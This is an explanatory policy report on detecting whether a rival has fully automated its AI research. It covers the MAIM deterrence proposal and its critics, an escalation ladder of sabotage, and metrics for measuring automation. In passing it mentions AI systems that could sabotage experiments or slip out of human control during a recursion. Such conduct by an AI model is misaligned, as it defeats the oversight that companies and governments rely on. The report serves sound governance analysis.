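# Detecting that a rival has automated its own AI research

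## What it means for AI to run AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, which includes finding ideas for better models, writing the code, running the tests and training the result. It can range from an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a bug to AI systems running the whole process.

The leading AI developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and Chinese (among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot), and the two governments watch each other's companies for national security reasons. Either government might one day need to know whether one of the other's companies has reached the high end of automating AI research. The question matters more because of proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it.

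As of December 2026, no company has announced that it has fully automated its AI research. AI systems write most of the code at the leading American companies, but people still set the direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the outside evaluator METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, probably in large part because of AI.

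### How a frontier model is made

A company builds a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, by repeating a cycle of work many times before release. Researchers first choose ideas, such as a change to the model's architecture, a cleaner set of training texts, or a new way of rewarding good answers. Engineers write the code to implement them. The team then runs experiments, often by training two small models, one with a change and one without it, and comparing them. Ideas that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips train a single model for weeks or months while staff watch for crashes and signs that the learning has gone wrong. Afterward, the team tests what the model can do and whether it is safe to release, and uses the results to choose the next ideas. Every step uses compute, the chips and running time needed to train and run models, and no company has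 enough of it to try every idea.

AI has taken on these steps unevenly, starting with coding. It now also runs experiments when a person sets the goal in advance. Anthropic's account of its own work, *When AI builds itself* (2026), reports that its Claude models already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. In evaluation, companies use language models on a very large scale to grade other models' output, which once required human judgement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

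AI agents' performance is uneven even within engineering. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

### Software engineering and research taste

Toner and colleagues divide the work between the two main research jobs at AI companies, research engineer and research scientist. Research engineers do software engineering in a broad sense, which includes writing code, keeping experiments from crashing, fixing bugs, looking for efficiency gains and assembling data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Their work depends on what the field calls research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

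Software engineering is easier to automate than research, partly because its results are easier to check. Code passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can have a model attempt a task thousands of times and score each attempt automatically. Testing a research direction may take months and a great deal of compute, and if it fails, people still argue about whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

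Research taste is hard to measure. Anthropic tried to do so using 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour on an open-ended problem. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. The best model had the better step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Picking the next step in a debugging session is also a narrower decision than choosing what a laboratory should work on next year.

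People who follow the field disagree about how much this gap matters. Anthropic thinks AI could speed research greatly without good taste, because breakthroughs are rare and most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it). It also thinks taste may turn out to be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more doubtful about the models' ideas but reaches a similar conclusion, because a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more of her own ideas than before. The essay also describes an obstacle in dividing scarce compute among rival projects, which takes bargaining between colleagues. That bargaining has little to do with intelligence and looks much harder to automate than coding.

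### A scale without a sharp edge

Three landmarks help in placing a company on the scale:

- **Assistance.** People do the research and AI speeds up pieces of it.
- **Directed automation.** AI does most of the tasks, while people set the goals and judge the results.
- **Full automation.** AI systems also set the goals and judge the results, and the work would carry on if the staff went home.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses "fully automated" only for the case in which AI systems run the entire process. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which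 it says would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that goal without fully automating its research in this sense.

Research in the middle of the scale is harder to classify than research at either end, as one of Anthropic's projects illustrates. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on the task's performance measure, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The project could be called automated because agents did the experiments, or human research with very good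 tools because people decided what was worth finding out.

Counting is also difficult because the total number of tasks changes. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even as AI takes over their old tasks. People can also become less central while their formal roles stay the same. For example, a manager who approves experiments may go from weighing each proposal to approving them all without scrutiny, with no change in her job title or the approval form.

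Access to a company's internal data does not remove the ambiguity. METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

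Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought that it already had. On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

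Speed does not reliably mark the boundary, because research can be highly automated with little speed-up, or the reverse. The usual measure of speed is the speed-up factor, the number of months of progress at the former pace that a company makes in one month. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why automating much of the work may not speed up the whole by much. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With half the work going ten times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster; with nine tenths of it going ten times faster, about 5.3 times. In a July note, METR (2026) made the related point that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output did not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of the job.

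A laboratory can automate much of its research yet speed up only modestly. It can also speed up substantially well before automation is complete. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this second possibility. Fist and colleagues raise the possibility that full automation will only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, because compute runs short or each further gain takes more effort.

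### Recursion and explosion

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls fully autonomous AI research and development "intelligence recursion". AI companies still use the older term, "recursive self-improvement", which suggests one machine rewriting itself. The paper instead describes a population of AIs that together design the next generation. In its example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies of it.

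Recursive self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion when its gains produce further gains so fast that capabilities leap far ahead. Fortune (2026), covering OpenAI's account of its progress, likewise described an explosion as a potential result of self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues say an explosion requires that the rounds of improvement come fast enough and do not quickly level off.

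Suppose a fully automated laboratory takes six months to build its first successor, and each generation is better than the last by the same amount. If every generation takes half as long to build as the one before, the process is an explosion, because the times add up as 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, and the total never passes twelve months however many generations there are. If every generation takes six months, progress is steady. If the second takes nine months and the third longer still, the process fizzles. All three processes are recursive, and an observer could not tell them apart in the first six months.

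There are reasons to expect some levelling off. Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. In a simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so if the chips stay the same, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. A hundred times more research labour would then give ten times the progress. Easy discoveries also run out, and faster research exhausts them sooner.

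Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* sets out a disagreement over how much such limits matter. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, thinks that automating research effort alone would not produce enormous gains, because compute is limited and AI systems would still lack data about the real world. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls limited compute the strongest objection to an explosion, but worries that AI could find ways to get much more out of the same chips. He finds the data objection less convincing, because the most relevant data are examples of people doing AI research, which AI companies produce themselves.

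Using AI to improve AI can alarm a rival even if it doesn't lead to explosive progress. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

### What an outsider has to infer

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not a change from human to AI researchers inside a building. The chips and power lines may look the same the week before and the week after, and the staff may still come in every morning. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. An outsider therefore has to infer the change from indirect evidence, such as the performance of the company's products, its purchases of chips and electricity, or what its employees say and do.

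Automated AI research may leave only faint traces. Companies commonly use a model internally before they release it, a practice called internal deployment. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are used outside the company. They also expect little evidence of AI taking over the most senior work, such as setting research strategy, until shortly before full automation. Even progress in plain view can go unnoticed. The Hyperdimensional essay compares the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and thinks only that both are very fast.

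An observer working from such traces can raise a false alarm, by concluding that a recursion is under way when it is not, or miss a warning, by failing to notice one that is. The less evidence a government requires before it reacts, the more false alarms it will have and the fewer warnings it will miss. Both errors are harder to define in the middle of the scale, where two analysts with the same complete file on a laboratory could disagree about whether its remaining human supervisors still decide anything.

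A correct conclusion can also come too late. The warning lag is the time from the start of a recursion until a rival government is ready to act on the evidence. It includes the time before any evidence is visible outside the project, the time analysts need to collect and interpret it, and the time officials need to agree on what it means. With a speed-up factor of ten, a six-month warning lag would give the project five years of progress at its former pace.

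## Why deterrence proposals treat full automation as grounds for sabotage

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it or make it fail. It usually relies on a red line, an act that triggers the threatened response once the other side detects it. In spring 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, a prominent attempt to apply deterrence to AI. Its main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion.

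### The argument for acting early

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 fast copies of an AI researcher that together do the work of a million people. Their argument needs only a tenfold overall speed-up in progress, which looks cautious next to the size of that workforce. In the square-root model that Cotra uses, a laboratory that went from 1,000 human researchers to the equivalent of a million would make progress about 32 times faster with the same chips. The real figure would be lower because the copies would need some of those chips to run on.

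A faster pace alarms a rival because it widens the gap between them. Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put China about six months behind the United States. Suppose a leader with that margin starts a recursion that makes its progress ten times faster, while the follower keeps its old pace. Six months later the leader has made five years of progress and the follower half a year, so the gap has grown from six months to five years. A defence of MAIM posted under the essay gives this widening gap as the reason to call a recursion a "bid for dominance" when other AI development may not be one.

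The rival is in danger whether or not the leading state keeps control of what it builds. A recursion could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the leading state keeps control of it, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the state could develop weapons that upset the nuclear balance, such as a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation. If the leading state loses control, the AI threatens every state, including the leader's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would likely end in loss of control, because present safeguards are unreliable, nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, and thorough human review would slow the process to human speed.

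Because both outcomes are dangerous, the rival does not need to guess the leader's intentions. Even a sincere promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not help if the leader lost control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the main reply to MAIM's critics, adds that an American promise would not reassure a state such as Russia anyway.

The rival therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it is complete, since it may be unable to afterwards. A leader that expects sabotage has a reason not to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position, because the largest data centres are easy to find and burying them would add years to construction. They say they are describing a dynamic between states and do not advocate attacks. They also do not want the standoff to last indefinitely, and imagine that states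 might eventually run a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits. MAIM is therefore a threat against a state that starts a recursion alone and in a hurry, so an outsider would have to establish that the state is acting alone and rushing, as well as that it has automated its research.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state may threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

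Both sides are supposed to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, writes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a gradual response also gives the target chances to back down. He adds that it suits an attacker that has to try the milder measures to find out how well they work.

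Espionage is the mildest step on the escalation ladder, and it is also how a state without inspection rights would learn that a rival had fully automated its AI research. If a company improves its security enough to keep spies out, that state loses the evidence it would need for a measured response.

### Why the line is at a recursion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would have been a more familiar threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because AI abilities develop unevenly. They point out that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". An AI system might endanger national security and still fail some definitions of AGI because it could not fold clothes. Because abilities do not all arrive at once, a threat tied to AGI would leave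 a rival unsure what to avoid, and Hendrycks and Khoja call AGI a vacuous threshold.

The original paper names three specific abilities for governments to watch instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Only autonomous AI research leads so directly to sabotage between states. The main worry about an AI virologist is that terrorists might obtain it, so the paper proposes keeping such models from them, an aim the United States and China could share. Automated AI research can improve every other ability, including military ones, and the state that has it benefits first.

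A red line at large data centres would be easier to monitor, but it would be too broad, because the same kind of building can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or run a hospital's software. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep using AI for economic growth, so they distinguish "destabilizing" projects from acceptable use and hope that greater openness will spare data centres that run consumer services from sabotage. They also suggest formal understandings against fortifying huge data centres, because even rumours of such a project could persuade a rival that someone was preparing to ignore the threat of sabotage.

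Treating full automation as the grounds for sabotage limits the threat and leaves most of the AI industry alone. It also means intelligence agencies would have to determine whether a rival's chips are being used for automated AI research or for something else.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAD a state retaliates against an attack, but under MAIM it acts preventively against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this preventive approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

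*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, expresses part of the contrast in a formula. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considering a nuclear first strike is indifferent between striking and waiting when the value it puts on victory equals

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage the state suffers if it does not, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. Take *D* as 100 and *I* as 1. If the strike has an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than 102 to justify it. If the chance is one in ten, victory must be worth more than 910. As the enemy's ability to strike back becomes more secure, *π* approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit, so both sides wait.

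Waiting is safe in that model because a state that waits survives. It may not be safe in a race to AGI, because the winner may dominate the loser completely, and if the winner fails to control its AI, the loser suffers the disaster too. The threat of retaliation afterwards does not restrain the leader, so MAIM is meant to restrain it beforehand by making any attempt to win the race likely to fail.

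Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A launch crosses an unmistakable line, the victim can see it coming and knows who did it, the victim's weapons survive, its counterstrike gets through, the weapons do not act on their own, and everyone understands all this. They think MAIM clearly lacks the unmistakable line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they have doubts about the other three.

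Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a retaliatory system. Sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who was behind it, and it does not require weapons that survive a first strike. That seems right, but it does not answer the objections about the line and its visibility. If anything, these matter more for prevention. A state that acts first has to infer a future danger from research still in progress, a judgment it would not need to make when retaliating after a nuclear attack.

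### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist of seven conditions, drawing on general work about deterrence:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is believable.
5. So is its will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
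7. The rival is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan. The implicit line is the start of a large-scale attack, and China could hardly conquer the island by force without launching one.

A state may not need to fully automate AI research to gain a dangerous lead. A laboratory built around OpenAI's planned automated researcher could be very fast and still have people supervising it, so it might not meet the threshold for sabotage. If the danger comes from speed, a threshold set at full automation could miss it.

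Even the company that builds a model has trouble monitoring its abilities. Abecassis notes that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task, and that further training or better surrounding software can considerably improve a finished model. Progress also tends to be general, so a model built to be the best programmer will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended. A foreign government has to judge these abilities from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of developers it is spying on. Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks it is circular to obtain them by threatening punishment, because only inspections could reveal the activity to be punished. Poor visibility is also Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers.

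A declared line is vulnerable to what strategists call salami slicing, approaching a forbidden goal in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. AI research can be automated this way without any deliberate plan. In September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as humans directed. A rival that had drawn its line at full automation would have no grounds to act on that report. The company might next let the AI choose some of the experiments, then check its choices less often. A rival that tolerated each step because it was small could end up allowing a recursion.

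Supporters of a red line for self-improving AI have also worded it differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites a statement from a meeting in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A recursion approved by a chief executive would satisfy that wording but still violate the line in MAIM. Field and colleagues also interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. The sample is small and probably not representative, since the interviewers had invited 182 people, but it suggests that researchers who share the worry can still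 disagree about where, or whether, to draw a line.

Abecassis also objects that using full automation as the trigger for sabotage leaves too little room between permitted use and danger. Companies may let AI agents develop software on their own, and similar agents might be used for AI research and then to develop a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He describes a working recursion as the latest point at which a state could possibly react. How late that is depends on whether a recursion takes weeks or years, which is disputed.

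Abecassis also doubts that the conditions about the threat are met. Sabotage can probably delay a project, but a developer can restore earlier work and carry on. In war games he took part in, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, only more slowly. War games are weak evidence about real states, and he acknowledges that the sample is limited. If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that expects to gain world dominance may accept the delay. The deterring state would then have to threaten harm beyond the AI project, and Abecassis considers such threats more dangerous and less stable.

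A state also might not be willing to sabotage a rival's project, because the rival can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a related problem about incentives. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is sabotaged. If that loss is *L*, the prize for success is *G* and the chance that sabotage fails is *q*, then continuing is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* and stopping is worth −*L*. Continuing is worth *q*(*G* + *L*) more than stopping, so it is the better choice whenever sabotage has any chance of failing.

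The calculation assumes that a state would lose as much by complying as by being sabotaged. With a narrow red line, complying might cost it less, because it could give up the recursion and keep its ordinary AI development, whereas sabotage might damage both. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference when they suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, so that a rival turns to safer ones. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it, which would leave less for research.

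It is hard to say whether governments would weigh all this calmly. Abecassis thinks leaders might be cautious for fear of losing a huge investment, but a rival's superintelligence might frighten them into recklessness. A government may also hesitate to restrain private companies if it believes they are its best hope of winning.

### Moving the line earlier

Abecassis concludes that states should draw their lines much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. A foreign government can find and count chip factories and large data centres. Both also come well before a recursion, so states would have more time to respond to a violation.

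Deterring rivals from concentrating compute would hold back advanced AI altogether, including its medical and economic uses, while MAIM would allow most of those uses to continue. Companies have already built very large data centres in both countries, so a limit on concentrated compute would have to be set above what exists now, or governments would have to agree to dismantle some of it. An earlier line is easier to monitor, but a rival is harder to deter when it has to give up more.

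Hendrycks and Khoja leave some room for this alternative. They say that if a recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as a usable line, their proposed monitoring arrangements could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. They disagree with Abecassis partly about the order of events. They expect the threat of sabotage to produce the monitoring, whereas he doubts that the threat can work until the monitoring exists.

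### Whether an ambiguous line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that deterrence does not require a precise line. Its purpose is to shape how a rival perceives risk, and uncertainty can do that. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Much of law also uses deliberately loose standards, such as "reasonable" care.

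Delaney, who co-wrote the earlier critique, took this point seriously in his later solo review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

These examples show that a threat can work without an exact threshold, but in each of them the act is visible. A government knows when its power grid has failed or when a foreign jet has crossed its border, and the only uncertainty is how much it will tolerate. By contrast, the deterring state may not know whether a rival has started a recursion. A company that doubts anyone can see inside its laboratory has little reason to worry about where the line is. The reply is therefore a better answer to the complaint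 that the line is vague than to the complaint that nobody can monitor it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that when talks have failed, a state can use escalation to show a rival which activities it will not accept, and that it could begin with mild interference. Delaney likewise expects China to start with smaller actions, which would leave time to negotiate. For this to work, the target has to recognise the interference and connect it with the right activity. If engineers mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, their government learns nothing from it. Open sabotage is clearer but more provocative, and it could be a serious mistake if the intelligence behind it was wrong.

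### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives a probability for each of three claims that together make up the prediction that MAIM will operate. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
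| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by six months or more. But the claim about China's actions already includes a six-month delay, so the claims about China's fears and actions alone give a 42% chance of a delay that long. The 25% seems better read as the chance that China imposes such a delay and the United States then gives way.

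These figures are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the product to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%. The estimate does not address whether MAIM would be good policy or how long a standoff would last, which Delaney treats as separate questions.

He gives no separate probability that China would notice a recursion, but his views on that are part of the reasoning behind his other numbers. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI development closely, since American companies are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent it, and he thinks a transition lasting months or years would leave time to respond. Against this, he lists the lack of clear red lines and the possibility that influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. If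 they do, China might have good information about an American laboratory and still not see the danger.

Delaney also points out that a government that wants MAIM to work might choose not to give its AI companies the strongest possible security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. One that prefers to race would protect its data centres and spread training across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier described a strategy in which the United States deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. A state might hide its work simply to make sabotage harder, so an outside observer cannot assume that secrecy means a recursion.

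### Deterrence proposals in 2026

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not appear to have published a revised version of MAIM in 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay is the fullest later statement, and Khoja has suggested that it may argue for AI deterrence better than the original paper. Academic work still treats the 2025 texts as the state of the debate. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the original paper alongside the critiques from Abecassis and from Wildeford and Delaney.

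A later RAND paper on American strategy toward superintelligence, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, compares seven approaches, including a different form of deterrence. Under this approach, called "Deterrence", the United States would halt its own frontier development above defined thresholds, as Clark describes it. The limit would be more explicit than MAIM's, and the United States would have to observe it first. RAND recommends keeping options open, partly by building better tools to understand the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad.

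Others emphasize agreement more than threats. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. These guidelines would need a workable definition of what they restrict. The Institute for Security and Technology, another American nonprofit, has started a project on self-improving AI, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, examines how to distinguish it from routine AI development.

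## What measurements inside a company can show

A company's own staff and any outside evaluators it lets in are best placed to notice that AI has taken over its research. They can see which jobs the chips are running, count the experiments and ask researchers how they spend their days. A rival government usually has much less evidence, so if insiders cannot tell, the rival probably cannot either.

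### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Some require experiments on AI systems, some require staff surveys, and the rest use company records. Several concern how well people oversee the work, for example whether a company would catch an AI that sabotaged its experiments. Seven others bear more directly on whether a company has automated its AI research. The paper gives the direction in which most of these seven should move as automation grows, but not the values they would have under full automation. Rough values follow from the definition of full automation.

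| Metric | Partial automation | Full automation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests of AI alone against people and AI together | People still improve the result | People add nothing | The company; outside testers who have the model |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI suggests and people choose | AI chooses | Senior staff; their government, through confidential reports |
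| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more planning and checking | Little or no research work | The company |
| Division of compute among activities | More goes to running models internally | Nearly all goes to work that AI chose | The company; its government, in confidence; outsiders, roughly |
| Capital share of research spending | High and rising | Close to 100% | The company; its government, in confidence |
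| Number of researchers | Could rise or fall | Could fall to almost none | The company; outsiders, roughly |
| Permission list for AI systems | AI may run experiments that people have approved | AI may set priorities and start large training runs without approval | The company |

The capital share is a company's spending on compute as a percentage of all its spending on AI research. It can rise because machines have replaced researchers or because the company has bought more compute, so the percentage alone does not show which happened. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers. Its capital share is 83%. The share rises to 91% if the company doubles its compute and keeps all its researchers, or if it keeps the same compute and dismisses half of them.

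Chan and colleagues suggest measuring researchers' time with automatic tracking software, which would raise privacy problems. As AI takes over coding, researchers should spend more of the day planning and checking. These measurements become harder to interpret near full automation, because the software would record hours spent reading an AI's reports as oversight even if the reader never changed anything the AI did.

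Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute toward internal inference, because AI systems use inference compute when they do research. But companies also run models internally to produce training data and to grade other models' answers, so a rise in inference could have a cause other than automation. Telling these uses apart would require sorting jobs by purpose, and the systems for doing so still need to be developed. Researchers are easier to count, but their number is harder to interpret, because a company whose tools make each researcher more valuable may hire more of them, and a fully automated one might keep its staff for months out of caution or habit.

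Tests that compare AI alone with people and AI together come closer to measuring whether people still contribute, but their results depend heavily on the people's skill and the choice of tasks. Well-defined tasks suit an AI working alone, while long, ambiguous ones favour collaboration, so a company could find that people add nothing on its tests and still rely on them to choose its research directions. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

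*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that metrics of this kind are lagging proxies and that nobody has said what value would indicate too much risk. The complaint about lag seems too broad, because a test can show that AI can do a job before a company hands the job over, and Chan and colleagues count such tests as leading indicators. The lack of a threshold is a more serious problem for a government that wants to threaten action if one of these metrics reaches a certain value.

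Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the metrics, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a recursion at a single company.

### How much faster researchers work

A company can ask its researchers how much AI speeds them up, but their answers tend to overstate how much faster research is progressing. In a May note on surveys of AI use, METR (2026) explains that people take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI does them quickly. METR would rather ask how much more valuable a person's work has become, but admits that respondents find this harder to think about.

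Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to a later claim about Anthropic's Mythos model in a post titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It asked Anthropic to define precisely what had become faster and suggested that a third party run the survey.

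Controlled trials have the opposite bias. METR has run trials in which software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. By February 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR 2026). The results therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considers its estimate of AI's benefit a likely lower bound. The method may stop working once automation is advanced enough to matter, because few people will agree to work without AI.

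Code is easy to count, but Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its code output from 2021–2024 to the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's July note, Thomas Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The models assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

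### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of how much of its research AI does, announcing that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic defines leading a task as completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the output. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the company would update its figures regularly.

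*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. Work that Claude "leads" corresponds to AL4.

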